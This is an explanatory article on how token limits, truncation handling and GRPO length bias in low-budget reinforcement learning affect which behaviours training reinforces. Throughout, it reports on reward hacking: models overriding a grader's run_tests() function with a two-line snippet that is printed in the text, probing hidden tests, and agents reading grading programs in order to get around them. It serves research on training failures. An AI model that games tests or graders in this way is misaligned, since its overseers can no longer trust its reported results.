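# Short rollouts and truncated context in low-budget reinforcement learning, and the long-horizon behavior they leave out

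## What the length limits are and why cheap runs set them low

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Every training run limits how much text the model may write, how many actions it may take and how much earlier text stays in its context. These limits are usually tight in low-budget runs, which a single researcher or a small group can afford and which typically train a model of up to a few tens of billions of parameters for hours or days.

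Tight limits matter to people who study how training goes wrong, because much of that research uses small models and cheap runs, while the systems it is meant to inform work on tasks that last for hours. Behavior that needs more room than the limit allows cannot finish, so it cannot earn reward and training cannot strengthen it. A limit can also favor shortcuts, because if an honest solution does not fit and a shortcut does, only the shortcut can earn reward.

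### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt therefore leads to different answers on different tries, and reinforcement learning depends on those differences.

Cheap experiments often use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, describes one training step. The software takes a batch of prompts, such as programming problems, and the model generates a group of rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the last token or action. A reward function scores each rollout. To calculate a rollout's advantage, the software subtracts the group's average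 score from the rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The optimizer then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model generates the next batch of rollouts.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models on coding problems and gave each program 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. If two rollouts in a group of sixteen pass and the other fourteen only compile, the average reward is 0.875, the two successes get an advantage of about +2.6, and the rest get about −0.4. If all sixteen only compile, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open-source training system, reports the same problem for groups in which every answer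 is right, and its algorithm discards groups that are all right or all wrong.

The optimizer can reinforce only strategies that appear in the rollouts, however much reward others would earn. If a strategy appears once in a group and scores well, the update makes it more likely, and it can become dominant within a few dozen steps.

An episode is the stretch of behavior that one reward covers. In single-turn training, an episode is one response. For an agent, a model that can use tools such as a command line, an episode may contain hundreds of responses with tool results in between, and the only reward comes at the end.

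A reward hack is behavior that earns reward without doing what the task's designer intended. Overwriting one's own tests is about the simplest example. Imagine a grading program that holds its test cases in a function named `run_tests()`. It loads that function, runs the model's answer, and then calls `run_tests()` to see whether any test raises an error. If the model's answer also defines a function of that name, the new definition replaces the old one:

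```python
def run_tests():
    print("all tests passed")
```

The grader calls the new function and gives full reward if the call raises no error, whatever the rest of the program does. Aria Wong built a training environment around this loophole, and a model with 4 billion parameters found it during training without being told about it. The models that Wu and Tang trained found much the same trick. It takes two lines of code and fewer than thirty tokens, so it fits under any commonly used length limit.

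### Three limits, and the behavior that needs room

The token limit is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate in one response. If a rollout reaches a limit before finishing, the software truncates it, or cuts it off. The turn limit is the maximum number of times an agent may act and see a result in one episode. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including the prompt and history, that the model can attend to at once. If a long episode outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarize the older text for the agent to continue.

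TRL, the library that contains the GRPO trainer, has a separate setting for each limit. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the token limit defaulted to 256 in mid-2026, as it did in much older versions. There is no turn limit unless the user sets one. The context window comes from the model's configuration unless the user overrides it, and Hugging Face recommends making it at least as large as the longest prompt plus the token limit. An older version also capped the prompt at 512 tokens and removed any excess from the left, so a long task description lost its beginning. The current settings no longer include that cap.

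The token limit can severely restrict the number of turns, even when the configuration sets no turn limit. Another page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an agent loop in which the trainer generates text, runs any tool calls in it, appends the results and generates again until the model stops calling tools or reaches the token limit. One token limit therefore covers the whole episode. The default settings allow unlimited turns, but the default limit of 256 tokens leaves space for only a handful of short tool calls.

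Several kinds of behavior need more steps or tokens than these limits allow. One is a multi-step reward hack, in which the early actions lead to reward only through later ones. For example, a model might submit odd answers for a few rounds to work out which cases a hidden test contains, then write a program that only returns the expected output for those cases. The horizon is the number of steps or tokens between an action and the reward it helps to earn, and it is long for those first submissions.

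Agents with tools can also string together exploits of the software around them. For example, an agent might list the files on the machine, find the program that will grade its work, read that program and prepare a way to get around it. Each action depends on the result of the previous one, so the agent needs enough turns as well as enough tokens. It may also gain something other than reward, such as network access or a password. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found at least one step toward an exploit in 13.8% of attempts at *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of programming tasks that run for hours.

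Extended deliberation is long written reasoning before an answer, in which the model tries an approach, checks it, backs out and tries another. It is a legitimate way to solve hard problems, and many current models use it, but a model would presumably plan a complicated hack the same way. This reasoning can take thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model of that name averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before it answers, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

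In the same comparison, taking the majority answer from sixteen GPT-4o tries per problem hardly improved its solve rate on a year's worth of such problems, even though the sixteen tries together used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1 did. The two models differ in much besides length, so this does not isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long one. A cheap run with a low token limit and large groups produces many short attempts.

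### Why length costs money

Generating rollouts takes up most of the time in a typical run. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues timed the stages of GRPO training on 32 GPUs for a model with 14 billion parameters and a token limit of about 16,000. Generating the rollouts took 72% of the time on mathematics, 66% on code and 71% on tasks graded by a second model. Computing the rewards took 5% to 13%, and updating the model's weights took 21% to 23%.

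Generation is slow for several reasons, all of which get worse with length. The most basic is that the model needs each token before it can generate the next, so a 2,000-token response takes 2,000 passes through the model in sequence. Adding GPUs lets a researcher generate more responses in parallel but does little to speed up each one. The passes also use the hardware inefficiently. Gao and colleagues note that generation is memory-bound, which means that a GPU spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating with it.

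Part of that data is stored attention state. Attention is how the model takes earlier tokens into account when it produces a new one. To avoid recomputing everything at each step, the software stores a set of numbers for every token so far, so the memory needed grows in proportion to length. A current model with 4 billion parameters has roughly 36 layers and stores roughly 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, which at two bytes a number comes to about 147 kilobytes per token. A rollout of 1,536 tokens then takes 0.23 gigabytes, and a batch of 256 takes 58 gigabytes. At 32,768 tokens, a single rollout takes 4.8 gigabytes and the batch more than 1,200. Wong's runs used four H200 GPUs, which have about 560 gigabytes in total and must also hold the model. If every rollout grew that long, the software would have to generate the batch in several waves.

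Attention computation grows faster than response length. Each new token is compared with all the earlier ones, so a response of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons. Going from 1,536 tokens to 32,768 multiplies the length by about 21 and the attention computation by about 455. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length and dominates in short responses, so the quadratic growth may have little effect on a small run until its responses get long.

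Long rollouts also leave GPUs idle. In standard synchronous training, no update can start until every rollout in the batch is complete, and rollouts vary enormously in length. Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of responses ended within 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest ran to the limit of about 16,000. GPU utilization peaked near 80% at the start of a step, but the GPUs that finished their responses early then sat idle until the last response was done. *DAPO* likewise attributes most of the generation time in synchronous systems to a small number of very long samples.

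This skew makes a low token limit a tempting and easy way to save compute. On a workload like the one Gao and colleagues measured, a limit of 2,048 would cut off fewer than a quarter of the rollouts, yet it would shorten the longest from about 16,000 tokens to 2,048, roughly an eightfold reduction. But a few prompts produce most of the very long responses, so the limit does not cut off rollouts at random. Gao and colleagues warn that leaving such prompts out distorts what the model trains on and may harm its performance.

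Their own remedy keeps the long rollouts but changes when they run. The system starts more prompts than it needs, for example 25% more, keeps the ones that finish first, and puts the slow ones in a queue. When the queue is full, it runs them together in a long round with the original limit. Training ran 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with veRL, a standard open-source system, and accuracy followed nearly the same curve. Other systems let updates proceed while long rollouts are still running, but the model then learns from text that an outdated version of it wrote. A low limit is therefore one of several ways to save time, and by far the easiest, because such scheduling takes engineering work that a small project can rarely take on.

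These runs are cheap by industry standards but expensive for an individual. One of Wong's basic runs took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. A version that used a fifth GPU to record the model's internal activity took about three and a half hours and cost around $60. Manifund, a platform where donors fund research projects, lists the whole project's cost as $7,909, made up of $7,025 for GPU rental and $884 for calls to an outside model that served as a judge. Neel Nanda, who mentored the work, explained there that the amount was high because reinforcement learning takes so much computation.

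At $60 a run, $7,025 pays for about 117 runs. If the limit had been 32,768 tokens, and response length and cost had risen in proportion, each run would have cost about $1,280 and the same money would have paid for five. This estimate is crude, because responses do not always lengthen to fill the limit, and costs rise faster than proportionally at long lengths. Comparing several methods requires repeated runs of each, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end quite differently. Five runs are too few for that. A low limit makes the repetitions affordable, so it is often a sound choice for the question at hand, even if it narrows what the answer covers.

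### How far apart the limits are

The token limits in published work span two orders of magnitude. The table gives the limits for some well-known training setups, along with their batch sizes where available. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of training recipes from published papers, supplies the values for DeepSeek-R1 and for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that aims to remove its bias toward certain response lengths. The last column multiplies the token limit by the number of rollouts. This product is an upper bound because many rollouts end early.

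| Training setup | Token limit | Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per batch | Most tokens in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL default, from Hugging Face | 256 | 8 | set by user | depends on setup |
| Aria Wong's environment | 1,536 | 16 | 256 | 0.39 million |
| Wu and Tang | 2,048 | 16 | 256 | 0.52 million |
| Dr. GRPO recipe, from Hugging Face | 3,000 | 8 | not given | not given |
| *DAPO* | 20,480 | 16 | 8,192 | 168 million |
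| *DeepSeek-R1* | 32,768 | 16 | 8,192 | 268 million |

The default limit of 256 tokens is more a placeholder than a recommendation, and the recipes in Hugging Face's own index go far above it. But someone who follows a quick-start example without changing the setting will train under that limit. The limits of 1,536 and 2,048 were chosen deliberately for small models writing short programs. Wong also switched off the model's reasoning mode, so the responses needed less space. The *DAPO* and *DeepSeek-R1* runs were meant to produce long reasoning from the start. Their rollouts are longer, and their batches are 32 times as large as those of the two reward-hacking projects. One batch under the *DAPO* settings can hold 168 million tokens.

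Wong's entire run could not have produced half of that. It lasted 200 steps, each with a batch of 256 rollouts (sixteen for each of sixteen prompts), for a total of 51,200 rollouts. At 1,536 tokens each, the run could generate at most about 79 million tokens.

Attempts at the tasks in *SWE-Marathon* are much longer. The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as rewriting the Kubernetes system in another programming language or building a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and its designers estimate that an expert would need between 40 and 400 hours for each. Agents have a time limit of two to ten hours, depending on the task. Across about 1,300 attempts, Desai and colleagues logged an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. A few very long attempts, the largest of which reached 877 million tokens, pull the average well above the median of 7.6 million. Wong's whole run totaled 79 million tokens,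 about as many as three average attempts.

That comparison mixes units. The 79 million are tokens the model could write, while the 27.2 million also include its input. An agent's software resends the history with every call, so an agent that makes 100 calls with an average history of 50,000 tokens uses 5 million input tokens, most of them repeats that the provider keeps in a cache. In the *SWE-Marathon* logs, the models wrote 192.7 million tokens, about 0.5% of all tokens. That is roughly 150,000 per attempt.

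Wong's limit of 1,536 tokens should therefore be compared with 150,000, which is nearly 100 times as long. At that length, 79 million tokens would cover about 530 attempts, enough for two training steps with batches of 256, where Wong had 200. The difference in price is greater than the difference in generated tokens, because reading the history also costs money. Desai and colleagues report that a single long attempt can cost hundreds of dollars with the commercial models they tested, several times as much as one of Wong's complete training runs.

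## What happens to a response that reaches the limit

Suppose a model with a limit of 8,192 tokens is working on a competition problem. It tries one approach, finds a mistake, starts again and is two lines from the correct answer when the software stops it at the limit. The checker finds no final answer, so the reward is zero, or −1 in systems that give −1 for wrong answers. A response that finished with the wrong number gets the same reward, and so does one that repeated a single line for 5,000 tokens.

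When a response reaches the limit, the researcher can have the optimizer use the reward as it stands, ignore the response, add a penalty that grows as responses near the limit, or estimate how well the unfinished text was going.

### Scoring it as wrong

Take a GRPO group of sixteen in which eight responses finish with the right answer, four finish with a wrong one and four run out of tokens. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. The eight right answers get an advantage of +1 and the other eight get −1. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so the update makes the whole interrupted solution less likely, including the correct steps at the beginning. (The strength of the push on each token also depends on whether the algorithm divides the loss by length.)

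This default amounts to a length penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) deliberately shortens a model's reasoning with a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and no longer than a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. A researcher who sets a low token limit only to save money trains on the same reward, with τ equal to that limit. *DLER* (2025) also treats truncation as a length penalty, the simplest one available. It reports that harsher truncation increased the variance of the rewards, which biased GRPO's advantage estimates and lowered accuracy.

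*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the consequences. He, Liu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning and trained it on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40% of its responses reached the limit. Accuracy on the training problems rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because the truncation rate fell steeply. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the same steps and improved only slightly afterward.

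A short derivation explains how both can happen at once. For a given problem, let *p* be the probability that the model finishes within the limit, and let *r* be the probability that its answer is right if it finishes. A truncated response earns zero, so the expected reward on that problem is

*p* × *r*

and training accuracy is the average of this product over all problems. An update can raise it through either factor. If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are right, accuracy is 42%. If the model then learns to write less, so that 90% finish but only 55% of those are right, accuracy rises to 49.5%. A run can therefore look as if it is learning the task while it learns to finish sooner.

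The fall in accuracy among finished responses may come from a change in the mix of problems rather than from worse reasoning. Accuracy is averaged over a whole batch, and the responses that newly fit within the limit probably come from harder problems, where the model is wrong more often. They would lower the average even if *r* stayed the same on every problem. The published curves don't show how much each explanation contributes.

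Learning to finish sooner has some value. When He and colleagues tested the model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for reasoning models, was about the same as before training, while its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. In a separate comparison, they trained one model at 16,000 tokens throughout and another at 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 afterwards. Both ended near 60% on the AIME, but the second took about 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps. Accuracy can also fall in a short first stage. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that in a similar stage, another model with 7 billion parameters became less accurate while its responses shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000.

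### Masking it out of the loss

The usual objection to scoring truncated responses as wrong is that the score is often incorrect. *DAPO* argues that punishing sound reasoning only for its length adds noise to the reward and can confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. It proposes overlong filtering, which masks truncated responses so that training on them makes their tokens neither more nor less likely. Adding this change alone to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%.

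He et al. tested two kinds of mask against no mask at the 8,000-token limit. The first removed truncated responses before calculating the group's average and standard deviation, so finished responses were compared only with one another. The second kept the zeros from truncated responses in the average but did not train on those responses directly.

With the first mask, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, as its designers intended, but the truncation rate climbed steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The report describes this as apparently "a form of reward hacking". The second mask gave results between those of the first mask and no mask.

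*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a closely related case with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a value model, or critic, while GRPO compares it with a group average. If the software excludes truncated responses from the training of both the critic and the model, the critic learns to predict the average reward of finished responses. The paper proves that, with an accurate critic, the update then maximizes this average, which does not fall when more responses overrun.

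The group average under Skywork's first mask has the same role as that critic, so similar algebra covers all three of Skywork's treatments. Below, ∇*r* is the change to the model that makes finished answers better, and ∇*p* is the change that makes finishing more likely. For large groups, without the division by the standard deviation, the expected updates on one problem are as follows.

| Treatment | Expected update | What happened at Skywork |
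|---|---|---|
| No mask | *p*∇*r* + *r*∇*p* | Truncation fell sharply |
| Mask after averaging | *p*∇*r* + (1 − *p*)*r*∇*p* | In between |
| Mask before averaging | *p*∇*r* | Truncation rose |

The pressure to finish is *r*∇*p* without a mask and zero with the first mask. The second mask multiplies it by the truncation rate, 1 − *p*, so 40% of the pressure remains when 40% of responses are truncated, and less remains as more responses finish.

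Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they masked truncated responses for both the model and the critic, the truncation rate approached 100%. Reward rose among the few responses that finished, but overall reward stayed low. When they masked nothing, reward collapsed repeatedly, which supports the concern *DAPO* raises about noise. The best of the three runs masked truncated responses for the model but not for the critic, though truncation still spiked and reward dropped near step 160.

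Skywork dropped masking for practical reasons. At a limit of 32,000 tokens, where the model usually finishes, all three treatments gave the same AIME accuracy, and the unmasked model used fewer tokens. When the limit rose to 16,000 in the next stage, the unmasked model's responses grew longer and more accurate, so the early penalties had done no visible lasting harm. He et al. suspect that the first mask failed to help partly because it left fewer usable responses in each batch. This matters on a small budget because every masked response ran to the full limit, so masking discards the rollouts that took the most compute.

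Other experiments do favor masking at short limits. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared masking with a negative reward at four limits. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were cut off at the start of training, masking clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16,000, nearly vanished at 24,000 and reversed at 32,000. At that limit, the model trained without masking scored 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% on a programming benchmark, against 70.2% and 45.1% for the model trained with it. The model trained without masking stayed ahead when both had 64,000 tokens at test time, so masking had not been better preparation for long answers.

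In *Part I*, a comparison of popular training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern, with a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. Many of the truncated responses at the higher limit were repeating themselves or unable to stop, while more of those at the lower limit were long but sensible. This plausibly explains the pattern, since a model should be penalized for looping endlessly, but penalizing it for a solution that was cut off adds noise. It does not explain why Skywork saw no benefit at 8,000 tokens with an even higher truncation rate. The projects used different starting models and data, and nobody seems to have settled the disagreement.

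The software can try to tell loops from interrupted solutions and treat them differently. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider masking a truncated response only if it contains no wrong answer and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. They mask the responses that qualify with a set probability. In their programming experiments, accuracy rose fast and then fell rapidly when all truncated responses were masked. Selective masking was more stable than full masking or none, and it reached a higher final accuracy. More masking also made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit. With a masking probability of only 30%, responses grew as much as under full masking, so even partial masking removes much of the restraint on length.

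Whether to score an unfinished response as zero or mask it depends on how people will use the trained model. If they will run it under the training limit, an unfinished answer is useless to them, so zero is the correct score. Masking would then train the model as if overrunning had no penalty, which doesn't match how it will be used. If they will give it 32,000 tokens, a solution that needed 9,000 would have succeeded, so zero is the wrong score. A low-budget experiment that tests its model at its own training limit is in the first situation. One meant to inform people about systems that work for hours is closer to the second.

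### A penalty that grows near the limit

*DAPO* also proposes soft overlong punishment, a penalty that grows linearly with response length over the last *L*_cache tokens before the maximum, *L*_max.

| Length of the response | Added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Up to *L*_max − *L*_cache | 0 |
| From there to *L*_max | ((*L*_max − *L*_cache) − length) / *L*_cache |
| Above *L*_max | −1 |

With *DAPO*'s settings, *L*_max is 20,480 and *L*_cache is 4,096, so responses of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. The software adds the penalty to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A right answer therefore earns 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at 20,480, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

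Under the formula, a right answer that ends on the final token earns 0, and a response that fails to finish earns −1 for correctness and −1 for length, so the drop at the limit is still two points. Among right answers that end in the last 4,096 tokens, shorter ones now earn more, which gives the model some pressure to be brief before it starts losing answers to the limit. With filtering and one other change already in place, adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%.

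The graded penalty may work less well when the limit is small. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested filtering and the graded penalty separately on a 3-billion-parameter model, using an arithmetic game called CountDown. Neither method improved performance. Filtering produced the longest responses, which they attribute to the lack of a penalty for overrunning, and the graded penalty produced the shortest, which they think limited exploration. Their limit was 3,072 tokens and their penalty stretch was 2,048. If the stretch lay inside the limit, as in *DAPO*, the penalty began at 1,024 tokens and covered two thirds of the permitted length, compared with one fifth in *DAPO*. A researcher who copies a penalty stretch from a large run into a small one can easily penalize answers of ordinary length.

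### Learning from the unfinished text

A value model makes it possible to train on a response before it reaches a final answer. The model predicts the eventual reward from the text so far, and if the prediction goes up after a passage, the passage probably helped. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses these predictions to train on incomplete responses.

Their system generates text in windows of about 8,000 tokens, up to a maximum of about 24,000 for the whole response. At the end of each window, the software updates the model on the text it has just produced, including text from unfinished responses. It replaces finished responses with new prompts and continues unfinished ones in the next window. A response that reaches the end of a window therefore doesn't count as a failure, and is cut off only if it reaches the overall maximum.

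The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of changes in the value model's prediction. If *V*ₜ is the prediction before token *t*, and no reward has arrived yet, the change at that token is

δₜ = *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ

and the advantage is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ and so on, up to the end of the text. Fan and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a change 60 tokens later counts for less than 5% of its size. The missing remainder of the response therefore has little direct effect on tokens well before the cut. At the cut itself, the formula needs a prediction for text that does not exist yet, and they assume that it equals the one before it, which makes the last change zero.

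Estimates are least reliable for tokens close to the cut, and the system can leave those tokens out of the update. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) recommended this for reinforcement learning on fixed-length trajectory segments, because the bias is large near the end of a segment.

A model with 32 billion parameters reached 62% on AIME 2024 with this method, and training took 60% less time than ordinary PPO with responses of 20,000 tokens. The drawback for a low-budget run is the value model, a second large network that takes up memory the rollouts also need. GRPO is popular on small budgets largely because it does without one. The method also relies on the value model instead of the checker to judge unfinished responses, though Fan and colleagues train it only on finished ones. If the value model has seen few successful long solutions, it may undervalue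 the early part of one.

Some tasks allow partial credit without a value model. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) has the model answer several problems in one response and gives credit for each correct answer completed before the limit. If four unfinished responses to a set of three problems contain zero, one, two and one right answers, the average reward is one third and the advantages still differ. Masking these responses would discard that information. This method works only if the checker can grade the parts separately, which is rarely possible for a single long program.

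### Reading the truncation rate

The truncation rate, which Skywork's plots label the clip ratio, is easy to record and separates the two factors in the Skywork derivation. If every truncated response counts as wrong, dividing overall accuracy by the share of responses that finished gives the accuracy among the finished ones.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) studied the phrases, or markers, that models use when they reconsider. The researchers fine-tuned a model to use one marker, then checked whether reinforcement learning removed it. About half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens, so a drop in the marker could have been a by-product of pressure against long responses. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted the marker only in finished responses. It still fell to 0.03% of its earlier rate, so they concluded that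 training penalized the marker itself.

In that longer run, the truncation rate fell from 23.3% to 18.6% over 400 steps, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. If truncated responses all counted as wrong, accuracy among finished responses rose from about 57% to about 84%. The extra finished responses alone would have raised overall accuracy to less than 47%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better answers, the opposite of what happened in Skywork's first 100 steps.

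A falling truncation rate is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about its task. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a set of training environments for language models, reinforcement learning cut truncation at a limit of about 32,000 tokens from 22.55% to 6.54%, and average length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. But training on mathematics and code also reduced truncation in the same tests, so it seems that many kinds of training can make a model finish sooner.

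The truncation rate also does not measure how much the optimizer can learn from a batch. At 40% truncation, most groups still contain both successes and failures if the truncated responses are spread evenly, but if they fill whole groups, those groups add nothing to the update. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* therefore recommends logging the share of groups in which the accuracy rewards differ.

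In experiments on reward hacking, the truncation rate may also fall because the model has learned to cheat. A model that switches from honest programs to the two-line override in Aria Wong's environment will finish more often and earn more reward. Skywork saw the same two trends when its model learned to be brief. The limit can also speed up the switch by lowering the average reward for honest programs. If these are right 70% of the time when they finish but only 60% of them finish, they earn 0.42 on average, against almost 1 for the override. With enough room to finish, they would earn 0.70. A researcher can't tell from the two curves which change has taken place, and has to read the responses or run the programs against tests that the model cannot override.

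## How length bias in GRPO interacts with the limit

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but its original form also divides by the response's length, so it reinforces each token of a short success more strongly than each token of a long one. This favors a reward hack such as the two-line test override, which is usually far shorter than an honest program. A low token limit also favors the hack, because it removes long honest successes from the group the hack is compared with.

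### The objective

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, write the GRPO objective for one prompt as

*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*T*ᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ )

and the optimizer adjusts the model to make the average of *J* over many prompts larger.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *G* | Number of rollouts for the prompt |
| *T*ᵢ | Length of response *i* in tokens |
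| *A*ᵢ | Advantage of response *i*: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation |
| ρᵢₜ | Probability of token *t* under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated it |
| ε | Clipping range, often 0.2 |
| clip(*x*, *a*, *b*) | *x*, or the nearer end of the range from *a* to *b* if *x* lies outside it |

(Some versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Many recent runs set it to zero.)

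The clipping is a safety device. Once an update has made a rewarded token more than 1 + ε times as likely, the term stops growing and that token gets no further push from the batch. At the first update on a new batch the model has not changed yet, every ρᵢₜ equals 1, and clipping has no effect. The push on each token is then proportional to

*A*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a length bias in GRPO. For the same advantage, a shorter correct answer gets a stronger push per token, and a longer wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token, so training favors brevity among correct answers and length among wrong ones.

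Dividing by the response length *T*ᵢ amounts to changing the reward. The standard method for raising expected reward multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. GRPO divides this sum by *T*ᵢ, which has the same effect as dividing the advantage by *T*ᵢ, so one right answer of 200 tokens counts as much as eight right answers of 1,600 tokens each.

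The token limit restrains only one half of this bias, the weaker penalty per token for long wrong answers. No response can exceed the limit *L*, so the penalty per token can't fall below *A*/*L*. If a wrong answer grows from 1,000 tokens to the maximum, its penalty per token falls to 1/2 of its original value under a limit of 2,000, and to 1/32 under a limit of 32,000. A low limit has no comparable effect on the preference for short right answers, which is the half that favors short reward hacks.

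### A group with one hack in it

The numbers in this example are invented. Eight rollouts attempt one programming problem under a limit of 2,000 tokens. One hacks the reward in 200 tokens, another solves the problem in 1,600, and both earn 1. Two finish with wrong answers after 1,000 tokens, four reach the limit before finishing, and all six earn 0.

When rewards are 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts succeed. If *k* of *G* rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each failure gets −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)) (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Balanced Aggregation*). With two successes in eight rollouts, these are 1.73 and −0.58.

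| Rollout | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Push per token × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 200 | 1 | +1.73 | +8.66 |
| Honest solution | 1,600 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.08 |
| Wrong answer (two of these) | 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Truncated (four of these) | 2,000 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

Each token in the hack gets eight times the weight of a token in the honest solution. But the two responses get the same total weight, because they have the same advantage and GRPO divides each response's loss by its length.

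The size of the push on each token matters because a model usually commits to one strategy or the other within a few tokens. Suppose the hack begins by defining `run_tests` and the honest program begins by reading its input. At the token where the two programs diverge, the model gets a push of 8.66 toward the hack and 1.08 toward the honest program. The honest program's remaining tokens also become more likely, but this mostly helps the model finish that program once it has started and does much less to make the model start it. These effects are never fully separate, because all tokens share the same network. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) use a similar simplification in a proof in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, where the first token of a response steers the model toward the rest. They conclude that when two correct answers have equal advantages and equally likely first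 tokens, the shorter one generally gets stronger reinforcement.

The six failures were presumably honest attempts too, and probably began the same way as the honest solution. If so, the pushes on that shared opening add up to 1.08 − 2 × 0.58 − 4 × 0.29, or about −1.2, and the update makes the opening less likely even though one program that began with it passed.

### What the variants change

Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed as "GRPO done right", divides by the same constant for every response, such as the token limit, instead of by the response's length. It also leaves the advantage as the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the hack and the honest solution both get an advantage of 0.75, and the failures get −0.25. Every token in either success now has the same weight, so the update at the token where the two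 strategies diverge no longer favors the hack for being short. The honest solution has eight times the hack's total weight because it has eight times as many tokens.

The choice of constant divisor changes only the overall size of the update, but it can confound a comparison between limits. If a researcher uses the limit as the divisor and raises it from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, each token's contribution to the gradient shrinks to an eighth. Common optimizers cancel most of a uniform change, but a fixed gradient-clipping threshold does not, so using the same divisor in both runs is safer.

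The *DAPO* system averages over all the tokens in the group, so it divides by the group's total length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, show that within a group this averaging differs from Dr. GRPO's only by a factor common to all the responses. Token averaging therefore also removes the hack's eightfold boost. However, it keeps the division by the standard deviation and introduces a different imbalance, which Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling. The original GRPO gives successes and failures equal total weight, but under token averaging, failures outweigh successes if they are longer, because they supply more tokens. In the example, successes average 900 tokens and failures about 1,667, so the failures have 1.85 times the total weight of the successes.

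Such gaps are common. When Fatemi and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, its right answers averaged 6,953 tokens and its wrong ones 14,576. (Harder problems probably account for part of the difference.)

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, considers the total weight of each response in the loss, while Liu, Chen and colleagues consider the weight of each token. No averaging rule can equalize both when lengths differ, so their accounts can seem to conflict. The guide warns that long responses dominate the loss under token averaging, and that the choice of average alone can make one run concise and another rambling. The extra weight of a long response strengthens the reinforcement if the response was right and the penalty if it was wrong.

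*Balanced Aggregation* averages over the tokens of successful and failed responses separately, then weights each average by its number of responses. In the example, each token in the hack gets the same weight as each token in the honest solution, and successes and failures get equal total weight.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO meant to stabilize the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. It replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response, and it clips whole responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues derive its gradient and find that it still divides by length. Their algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels that division but keeps the division by the standard deviation.

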